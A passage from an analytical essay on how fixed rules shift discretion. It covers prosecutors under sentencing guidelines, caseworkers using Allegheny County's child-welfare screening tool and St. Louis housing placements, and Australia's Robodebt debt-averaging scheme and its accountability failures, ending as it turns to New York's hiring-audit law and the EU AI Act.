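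The figures for Ramsey County, which contains St. Paul, look more like displacement. In 1978 a felon there was 14 percentage points more likely to get a deal over the sentence than a similar felon in the six counties outside the Twin Cities. By 1981–82 a felon in Ramsey was 54 points less likely to get one. Over the same period, the gap in charge dismissals, which were more common in Ramsey, grew from 14 points to 37. Once the guidelines had fixed many sentences, prosecutors there seem to have bargained over charges instead. Miethe reports these figures as differences between counties and found no sign that they concealed greater social bias. A new office policy could also explain them, and Minneapolis showed no similar shift from sentence bargaining to charge bargaining.

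Miethe's samples also include only people who were convicted, so they miss any case that a prosecutor dropped entirely. The guidelines largely fixed the sentence for the roughly 20% of felons who were due to go to prison, but placed few restrictions on the jail time judges could give everyone else. For most defendants, judges had therefore lost little discretion that could have moved to prosecutors.

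### The District of Columbia and the value of a bargain

The District of Columbia adopted voluntary sentencing guidelines in 2004. In *Displaced Discretion*, Stephen Vance and J. C. Oleson compared charge bargaining in the District's Superior Court before and after the guidelines. They measured how often prosecutors reduced or dropped charges and how far the charges fell in severity. Most of the changes they found were small and not statistically significant.

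The guidelines did affect judges. The D.C. Sentencing Commission (2017) reported that more than 90% of felony sentences complied with them each year from 2010 to 2015. In early figures from Vance's 2009 dissertation, also called *Displaced Discretion*, prison sentences for comparable non-drug crimes differed from their average by 14.1 months in 2003 and 8.5 months in 2005. If both sets of figures are right, judges became more consistent without prosecutors bargaining much more, as the first hypothesis predicts.

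The number of plea bargains doesn't show how much each one shortens a sentence. Suppose a prosecutor reduces charges in 40 out of 100 cases, both before and after the guidelines. If a reduction used to take four months off a sentence and now takes off eight, the prosecutor's decision has twice the effect, although the count has not changed.

Vance, Bushway and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, measured how bargaining affected sentence length, using 266 sentences from before the D.C. guidelines and 263 from after. Anne Piehl and Shawn Bushway had developed the method in an earlier study. It starts with a statistical model that predicts a sentence from the defendant's record and the charge at conviction. The researchers then put the original charge into the same model. If the model predicts 30 months for the original charge and 22 for the final one, the bargain reduced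 the predicted sentence by eight months.

Vance and colleagues found that prosecutors bargained over charges as often as before, but that a bargain affected sentence length slightly more. They call the resulting displacement of discretion modest. It fits the direction the hydraulic theory predicts, but it is small enough that critics of the D.C. guidelines have little reason to worry.

### Why the studies disagree

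Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers measuring different things. Miethe asked mainly whether plea deals had become more biased, Vance and Oleson asked whether they had become more common, and Vance and colleagues asked whether they had come to matter more. The answers could differ even within one court. Piehl and Bushway found such a difference when they compared two counties in Maryland, where guidelines were voluntary, with one in Washington State, where they were binding. Prosecutors bargained more often in Maryland, but each bargain changed the sentence more in Washington.

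Whether a guideline is binding matters too, since people have little reason to go around a voluntary one, but binding rules do not always produce more displacement. For a serious first-degree felony, Minnesota's guidelines gave judges a range of 44 to 52 months, while Ohio's, which took effect in 1996, allowed 36 to 120. Displacement should therefore have been weaker in Ohio, but when John Wooldredge and Timothy Griffin studied more than 6,000 suspects there, they found that prosecutors reduced charges more often after the guidelines among defendants who pleaded guilty. Four other measures, including the severity of the initial charges, did not change significantly. In Indiana, which replaced flexible sentences with fixed ones, plea bargaining rose from 62.4% of cases to 78.4%, though a busier court might also bargain more under any sentencing law.

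With so little data on charging, researchers have had to use small or incomplete samples. Vance collected the charges in the D.C. cases by hand. Samples of 266 and 263 are too small to reveal modest changes. If about half of defendants get a charge bargain, the rate would have to move by eight or nine percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Finding "no significant change" in samples this small is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

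Tuttle's result is the most convincing of the group because it draws on tens of thousands of cases and a threshold that moved on a known date. But it concerns a mandatory minimum, while the D.C. and Minnesota studies concern guidelines, so the findings do not really contradict each other. Prosecutors may push a case over a threshold when that adds years to the sentence, but not bother when a judge can ignore the threshold.

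### When discretion moves

Tuttle's own data support that last explanation. Cases cluster at the quantities that trigger a minimum sentence the judge must impose, but not at the quantity thresholds in the federal guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. In 1979, Stephen Lagoy and colleagues predicted that prosecutors would have the most influence where the law bound judges tightly and sentences were severe.

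Someone must also be able to change the number the rule uses. The weights of seized drugs, which a laboratory can measure, show no cluster, but the totals that prosecutors attribute to defendants, which are estimates, do. Numerical triggers on AI models raise the same question, since those numbers may also be estimates.

For judgment to move to the person who supplies the number, that person must want a different result from the one the rule would otherwise give. The D.C. commission based its guidelines on the sentences judges had already been giving, and lawyers on both sides said in focus groups that the ranges captured the middle of past practice. Most prosecutors there had little to gain by getting around the guidelines. In crack cases, by contrast, recording a few extra grams could secure a ten-year minimum.

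Finally, checks on the facts make some difference. Clustering fell after *Alleyne* but did not stop. Most federal prosecutors, though, showed no clustering even when the standard of proof was low and they had the same opportunity as colleagues who did.

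## Child-welfare and housing scores: judgment in the intake interview

Staff at welfare agencies that score people at intake can influence the score, much as prosecutors in crack cocaine cases could adjust the quantity that decided the sentence. A typical scoring tool uses a formula to turn a person's answers or records into a number, and a number above some threshold triggers a default action, such as an investigation or a place near the top of a housing list. The formula always gives the same score for the same entries, but two workers may record the same story differently.

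Allegheny County (2024), the local government for the Pittsburgh area, sees this as a drawback of the checklists that many child-welfare agencies use. The lists often contain subjective items, and caseworkers make mistakes filling them out. The county had no assessment tool until 2016, when it adopted one that draws mainly on government records.

### How Allegheny County screens calls

When someone calls about a child who may be at risk, Pennsylvania state staff first classify the report. An allegation of abuse, as state law defines it, always leads to an investigation. Most reports allege neglect, and the county decides whether to investigate those. A call screener gathers information, looks up the family's records and makes a recommendation. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and passes the case to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

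*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, which used records of earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice, mental health treatment and public benefits. One statistical model predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and another predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest of these scores. In an example from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), one sibling scores 1 for another report and 15 for foster care, the other scores 10 and 3, and the screener sees 15.

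If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen showed a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could still close the case after documenting a reason. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors did this for 21.0% of the children with that label. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that about a third of such cases were not investigated. Their figure is probably higher because they used the labels that workers had actually seen, some of which were wrong. Supervisors had also made the final decision before the tool was introduced, so the rule mainly required them to give a reason for not investigating.

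The county has since changed the tool several times. The second version, from November 2018, dropped public benefits and added birth records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool as part of the county's current process and names the third version, from July 2019, as the latest. An investigation is now the default if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a low-risk default recommends against investigating, and a screener can depart from it without a supervisor's approval. In both cases the screen shows a label and no number. But the paper's data end in September 2019, so they can't show how workers use the tool today.

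### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros where a family's record should have shown something, such as an earlier case. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

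The workers did pay attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of cases, probably because the agency had no capacity for more, but they chose different ones. Among cases that met the mandatory rule when correctly scored, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

They did not follow the wrong scores blindly, though. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If a case should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labeled "mandatory", compared with 66% of all cases with that label.

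Investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others.

This is good evidence that people can catch a data fault but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works, because the screeners could look up the correct records on another screen and had heard the call themselves. They had also learned the job without a score, and newer staff might be slower to doubt the tool. By July 2021, at least four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* had never worked without it.

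### Racial gaps with and without the tool

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool alone decided, and every case with a score of 15 or more was investigated. Under that policy, the county would have sent investigators to 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool sent them to 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

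The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses and published the results as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share of children investigated (corrected data) | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
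| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held after the data were corrected, but the tool's advantage in accuracy did not. In the first analysis, the tool alone predicted children's outcomes more accurately than the workers did (51.0% to 46.5%). In the corrected data, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%), and the researchers no longer think their data can settle which is better.

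The corrected figures also show that the gap was about the same before and after the tool was introduced. So in these data, workers kept the tool from widening the gap but did little to narrow the existing one.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, so workers' decisions with the tool should be compared with their decisions before it. They looked at almost 80,000 referrals, mostly for neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mainly among the high-scoring cases where an investigation was the default. The gap also became more consistent across workers. If that is right, the default removed some discretion, as the first of the three hypotheses predicts, and some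 of that discretion had been harmful. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, which calls for some caution, but their data cover far more years than the other study's. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that access to a score reduced racial gaps in investigations, though there the reduction was among low-risk children.

In the interviews, workers gave some reasons for departing from the score. Many thought it punished families for having used public services, which are more likely to hold records on Black families. Some discounted reports they thought came from prejudiced callers. One caseworker wanted to close a case that had scored 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Cheng and colleagues did these interviews three years after the period they measured, so the explanations are plausible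 but untested.

### Choosing what goes into the score

The tool uses the records of everyone listed on the referral, but a worker still decides whom to list. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a mother who had no history with the agency. Once the father's name was on the report, the case became an automatic investigation, because he had children with other people who had long histories. Another screener pointed out that a listed father might not have seen the child for 12 years.

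Workers also choose the type of allegation from a fixed list that includes "Neglect" and "Parent/Child Conflict". The county added allegation type to the model in 2018 because workers had complained that the score did not account for what callers said. This choice is one of the few ways a screener's own reading of a case can change the score. One worker who knew this reported not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if they would push the score up unfairly.

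The county had told its workers little about the model, for fear that they would manipulate its inputs, so they figured out for themselves how it worked. They bet on what a score would be. Some left a relative out, ran the tool, then put the relative back and ran it again to see the difference.

Kawakami and colleagues present these trials as attempts to understand the tool, and do not report anyone keeping a false entry to get a convenient score. The tool uses the saved case file, so a worker could not change much without making the file inaccurate. The interviews show that workers can influence the score through data entry, but not how often they do so to get the result they want.

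They do suggest why a worker might prefer entering a milder allegation type to an override. An override requires a written explanation, which workers found tedious, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some staff said they sometimes agreed to an investigation against their own judgment so nobody could accuse them of ignoring the tool. Entering a milder allegation type requires no explanation and does not count as an override. If the county discouraged overrides more strongly without checking the entries, some of this discretion could move into them, where it is harder to see.

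The problem also occurs outside Pittsburgh. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of observation at another American agency, where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. The caseworkers also had to do extra work to repair the disruption faulty systems caused.

### Questionnaires for homeless people

A housing questionnaire depends much more on the interview. The best-known American example is the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. Interviewers ask homeless people about topics such as their health, drug use and recent emergency room visits, and the answers are added up into a score. Many cities have used this score to decide who gets help with housing first.

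A caseworker could change that total without touching the formula. Someone who denies using drugs on their first night in a crowded shelter might admit it a month later to a caseworker they trust. If a client hesitates over whether a clinic visit counts, the caseworker can say yes, say no, or just read the question again. A caseworker could also mention beforehand that more serious problems mean a higher place on the list, much as staff at Boston's housing authority told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Researchers could measure how much this matters by having two caseworkers interview the same people separately and comparing the scores. The Allegheny interviews are only indirect evidence, because they concern a different tool and a different kind of entry.

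*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies how caseworkers in St. Louis placed homeless households from 2008 to 2014, before the city's services adopted the VI-SPDAT. Caseworkers had no written rule for choosing between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which gives more support but has fewer places.

The researchers therefore had to estimate what the usual choice would have been. They trained a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions, to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and disability. They treated its prediction as the default and counted any other placement as discretion. By this definition, caseworkers used discretion in 21.3% of cases.

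That percentage measures how often caseworkers did something unusual, not how often they broke a rule. It also depends on the model. The simplest tree the researchers tried gave 23.4%, the most complex gave 19.7%, and a much more flexible model gave 18.8%. Some "departures" may be cases the tree got wrong, and the researchers say they cannot tell how many.

### When caseworkers depart from the usual choice

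Whether caseworkers departed from the default placement depended partly on which beds had recently become free. In the week after about four more households than usual left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the default fell by 19%. In the week after about six more than usual left the shelters, the odds rose by 16%. So two similar households could get different placements because they arrived in different weeks.

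The odds of a departure were also about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and about 24% lower at weekends. They were lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal financial year starts.

Pokharel and colleagues explain such patterns with a model in which a caseworker can depart from the default only a limited number of times. Suppose she has one departure left and two placements to make. Half the time the default is the best choice and departing from it would gain nothing, and the rest of the time departing would gain 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the departure for the second placement would therefore gain 5 points on average, so she should use it on the first only if it would gain at least that much.

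How often she departs depends on how the gains are spread across cases, not on their overall size. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should save her departures for them, but if most gains are similar, she has little reason to wait. Making every gain a hundred times larger wouldn't change how often she departs, because the value of waiting would grow by the same factor.

The busy Mondays and Octobers are consistent with similar gains, but also with a shelter system that has few staff at weekends, where difficult cases wait until Monday. The researchers accept that they cannot tell which explanation is right. They also looked for evidence that caseworkers responded more strongly to free places as the year went on, and found none. The finding about free beds is firmer, but it is consistent with any theory in which scarcity affects discretion.

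This evidence comes from St. Louis before it had a mechanical control, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show what such a control does to discretion. If placements under the VI-SPDAT followed the score closely, but scores started to rise whenever transitional housing had free places, that would suggest caseworkers had begun to use their judgment in the interview instead of in the placement decision.

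### Correcting errors or doing favours

The case for leaving room for judgment at intake is that a score misses things a worker can easily see. Allegheny's screeners mentioned parents in custody disputes who keep reporting each other, and every report can raise the score. They also knew of a father whose record had raised a child's score even though he was in jail and had no contact with the child. A formula that only counts reports and adds up family histories will get these cases wrong.

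But the same freedom allows prejudice and favouritism. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool was introduced, referrals of Black children were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals of white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The screeners who produced that gap were also using professional judgment, and most probably thought they were judging each case on its merits.

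Good judgment can be hard to tell from favouritism in the St. Louis records. The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing were less vulnerable than similar households that stayed with the default. Caseworkers may have preferred easier clients, but the researchers estimated that these households also stood to gain more from the move, which suggests that caseworkers were giving scarce places to those who would benefit most. There was no such difference in gains for households that caseworkers moved down to a shelter, so that explanation has less support in those cases.

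Colleagues may provide some check on a worker's discretion. In *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020) found that social workers in Danish child protection use discretion together, by consulting each other. Cheng and colleagues saw the same in Pittsburgh, where screeners overheard each other's calls and asked for second opinions. Consultation makes it harder for one worker to do a favour unnoticed, but it does little about a prejudice that the whole office shares, and informal conversations leave no record for an auditor.

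Families are best placed to spot a wrong entry because they know which relatives have any contact with the child. But neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the score, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

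## Australia's Robodebt: a fixed formula and missing accountability

From about July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a fixed formula to decide whether people had to repay some of their welfare benefits. The formula assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight, and many had not. Unlike Allegheny County, the government showed people its figures, but it left them to prove the figures wrong.

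In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment approving compensation for the victims, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the formula might not be legal. Robodebt therefore bears on whether anyone is held accountable for a mechanical decision, as well as on where the discretion behind it went.

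### From a mismatch to a debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and the law behind it. A royal commission, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, reported on both departments in July 2023. The overview of its findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how Human Services had looked for overpayments before Robodebt.

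For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's. If employers had reported more income than a person had declared, officers treated the mismatch as a reason to look at the file. Each year they reviewed the roughly 20,000 files that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if the figures still did not match, require the employer to provide details of what it had paid.

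Under Robodebt, a mismatch led to a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct a figure for their past income. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the resulting fortnightly income was more than the person could earn without losing benefits, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department could add a 10% penalty. The department then took the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

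Replying did not always help. Some people correctly confirmed their income for the year, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

Human Services planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. From September 2016 it sent about 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

### How averaging creates a false debt

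Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports that she earned nothing in that time.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging records | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income she seems to have hidden while on benefits | – | A$1,000 | A$13,000 |

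If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simpler test than the real ones), she seems to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. That makes a debt of A$5,850, which the penalty raises to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

The software's arithmetic is correct, her income for the year is right, and anyone else with the same entries would get the same debt. But the law based benefits on what a person actually received each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it, and an annual total cannot show fortnightly income.

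If her employer had told the tax office exactly which half of the year she worked, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and got the right answer. But employers were allowed to give the whole financial year instead. So she might owe A$6,435 or nothing, depending on how her employer's payroll office had filled in a tax form.

Income averaging does little harm to people on a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, an Australian professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially at risk because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

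### The officer's work passes to the recipient

Under Robodebt, officers no longer checked with employers. Officers had sometimes used income averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person agreed that the result matched their real income. Robodebt made averaging the default for anyone who did not supply better income information.

Recipients now had to do the checking, though they were worse placed to do it. They could not legally require a former employer to answer, as an officer could, and some employers had gone out of business. Human Services asked for details from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number to push people online.

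Recipients had no choice over how the rule applied to them, so they gained no useful discretion. They could influence the facts it was applied to, but how much depended on whether they had moved house, could use the website, or had kept old payslips, none of which had any bearing on whether they had been overpaid.

Officials had reason to expect that many people would not manage it, because only about 40% of people made contact in trials in 2015. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

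### Choosing the formula

Officials in Human Services came up with the scheme in late 2014, when the government was looking for savings. Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and separate policy advice was that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, received a briefing that the law would have to change. He agreed that the departments should develop the idea and work on the necessary changes.

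By 3 March the draft cabinet proposal said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, found that the proposal was one of 51 in the same ministerial budget submission. Ministers on the committee worked from summaries and usually paid little attention to the full proposals.

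The proposal came with a checklist that covered whether it needed new legislation, and the officials' answer was decisive. If they had answered that it did, the government would have had to ask parliament to change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

The Dutch parliament changed the law on student grants and traffic fines before agencies fully automated them, whereas Australia programmed its software with a rule that differed from its existing law. Much of the judgment that officers had used on individual files therefore moved to a small group of senior officials, who made one decision for hundreds of thousands of people. This fits the second of the three hypotheses, that a rule moves discretion elsewhere. The third also has some support, because officers had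 sometimes averaged incomes before, when fewer people would have noticed.

### What officials did with the warnings

After the scheme began, officials still had to choose how to respond each time somebody questioned whether it was legal.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | The cabinet proposal leaves out both averaging and the legal risk |
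| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, ACOSS, writes to the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and maintain that nothing has changed |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examines the scheme's legality | Social Services gets new in-house advice that supports averaging "as a last resort" |
| By mid-2018 | Members of a tribunal that reviews officials' decisions reject debts based on averaging | Human Services corrects those debts and goes on averaging |
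| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging impermissible | Social Services never has the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for a debt that its recipient has challenged in court | Human Services recalculates that debt to try to end the case, and seeks a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

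The responses to the tribunal and the court case both allowed a person who challenged a debt to get it corrected, but the rule survived because the challenge never reached anyone who could strike it down. Human Services could have tested averaging at a higher level by appealing against the tribunal's decisions. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. The appeal route, normally a safeguard against a rigid rule, may have helped to keep this one going.

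The Ombudsman's investigation also ended up protecting the scheme. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier legal advice, Social Services eventually handed over the 2014 warning. The department said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct their income figures, which had removed the legal problem. But the original plan had already included that step. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

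### Who paid and who answered

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected, about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, and cancel the unpaid debts. The scheme was supposed to save money, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts its cost at about A$565 million.

Victims also brought a class action, which the government settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then revealed thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim that particular officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

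A person who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the fixed payments should be complete by March 2027. The first individually assessed payments are due in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

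The government pays all this money, and holding individuals to account has been harder. The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the Commission recommended investigations by the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a legal body, heads of departments and the agency governing the public service, and all those investigations have now finished. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had broken the service's code of conduct.

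The anti-corruption inquiry took longest. In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. An inspector then found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, so a deputy without one took over and published the results in March 2026.

The investigation concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell.

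Nobody will be prosecuted as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission makes its findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court's, and the key admissions in its investigation cannot be used in a criminal case. Bovens's definition of accountability requires both an explanation and possible consequences, but here the procedure that obtained the explanations also kept them out of criminal court. Both officials had also retired, which limited what their employer could do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former public servants.

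### Four kinds of responsibility gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes four problems that people loosely call a responsibility gap. Robodebt was simple software with no machine learning, but the categories still help to separate its failures.

A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody had enough knowledge or control. Anyone who knew that Robodebt used averaging could have worked out that it would produce false debts. But different people knew the formula and the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that developed the scheme, which had not properly involved its own department's lawyers. Some officials honestly believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle from what officers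 had done before. Robodebt therefore left a partial culpability gap. The two corruption findings are about misleading other officials, and neither assigns blame for the false debts themselves.

The moral accountability gap concerns people who act through a system and cannot explain their actions to those affected. Under Robodebt, the department did not explain in its debt notices how it had calculated the debt, and its compliance officers struggled with the system too. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, worries about adaptive systems whose trade-offs no single official can fully explain, but Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could have explained over the phone. People went without an explanation because the department left it out of the notices, an omission it could easily have fixed.

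A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an account of what a public body has done. Australia had an Ombudsman, a tribunal and a parliament to obtain that account. But Social Services misled the Ombudsman, and Human Services largely ignored the tribunal. When a Senate committee made critical findings, the government responded by citing the Ombudsman's report. The gap closed more than three years after the scheme ended, once the Royal Commission had obtained more than 958,000 documents.

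The active responsibility gap was probably the most damaging. It exists when the people who build and run a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. Nobody tested the online screens on users before the launch or consulted the groups that worked with welfare recipients. Managers at Human Services faced an unrealistic timetable and pressure to deliver savings. Ministers relied on their departments, and the Ombudsman relied on what the departments told him, so each check depended on an earlier one that had failed.

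### Was responsibility clear all along?

Another view is that everyone's duties were clear but nobody enforced them, so there was no real gap. Nataliya Ilyushina, an academic quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that people misjudged what the machine could do and that the machine itself did not fail. The written rules support this view. Cabinet rules made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of their proposals. The law required the head of Social Services to duly consider relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy, and Human Services was supposed to pass important decisions on.

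The government's liability also looks clear, since Beach thought that holding it responsible for its officials' acts would have been "smooth sailing". It was much harder to prove that particular officials had committed misfeasance in public office. A court would have needed to find that an official knew the scheme was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. Because of the settlement, no court will decide this.

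Two official inquiries had much of the same evidence but disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission reasoned that he knew the scheme used averaging and had read a few weeks earlier that this would need a change in the law, so he should have asked why the new proposal said otherwise. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought a minister with 51 proposals to present could rely on his department's assurance that no legislation was needed. It also thought that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

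The two commissions also disagreed about what officials had believed. The final proposal included as many reviews as the first version and nearly the same projected savings (A$1.1 billion, down from A$1.2 billion). The Royal Commission therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Wilson had believed this for a time because Human Services had assured her of it.

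If duties had been as clear as the rival view implies, the inquiries should have agreed more easily on who had breached them in 2015. The view is much stronger for the period from early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many false debts and ACOSS had already explained the problem to the minister. By then officials could see that something was wrong without combining scattered facts, yet the government ran the scheme for almost three more years. Beach also considered the case for misfeasance stronger from 2017 onwards.

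Enforcement has disappointed many people since. ACOSS (2026) called the anti-corruption findings devastating for victims. The economist John Quiggin (2026) goes further, arguing in *The case for abolishing the NACC* that the anti-corruption law, as the commission interprets it, gives little or no power to act against politicians and senior officials. The commission agreed that serious maladministration had occurred but says this is not usually the same as corruption. On that reading, a person can do great harm through carelessness and no anti-corruption body can act.

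The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several of which addressed judgments that had gone unseen. It recommended that proposals to the cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments not leave legal advice in draft for more than three months without recording why. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain them in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. By February 2026, the government had largely implemented the recommendations on cabinet proposals and legal advice.

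Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes. A legal opinion attached to a proposal, for example, covers only the scheme that officials describe to the lawyer. In February 2015, Human Services was assuring Wilson that its scheme would not use averaging.

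## New York's hiring-audit law and the EU's high-risk filter: who decides that a rule applies

The officials behind Robodebt avoided a vote in parliament by saying that their scheme needed no new legislation. Two laws on AI similarly leave companies to judge whether rules apply to them. In New York City, employers must have their automated hiring tools audited every year, but each employer decides whether its software counts as such a tool. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and the company that makes a system is usually the first to decide whether they apply to it.

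### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city enacted it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

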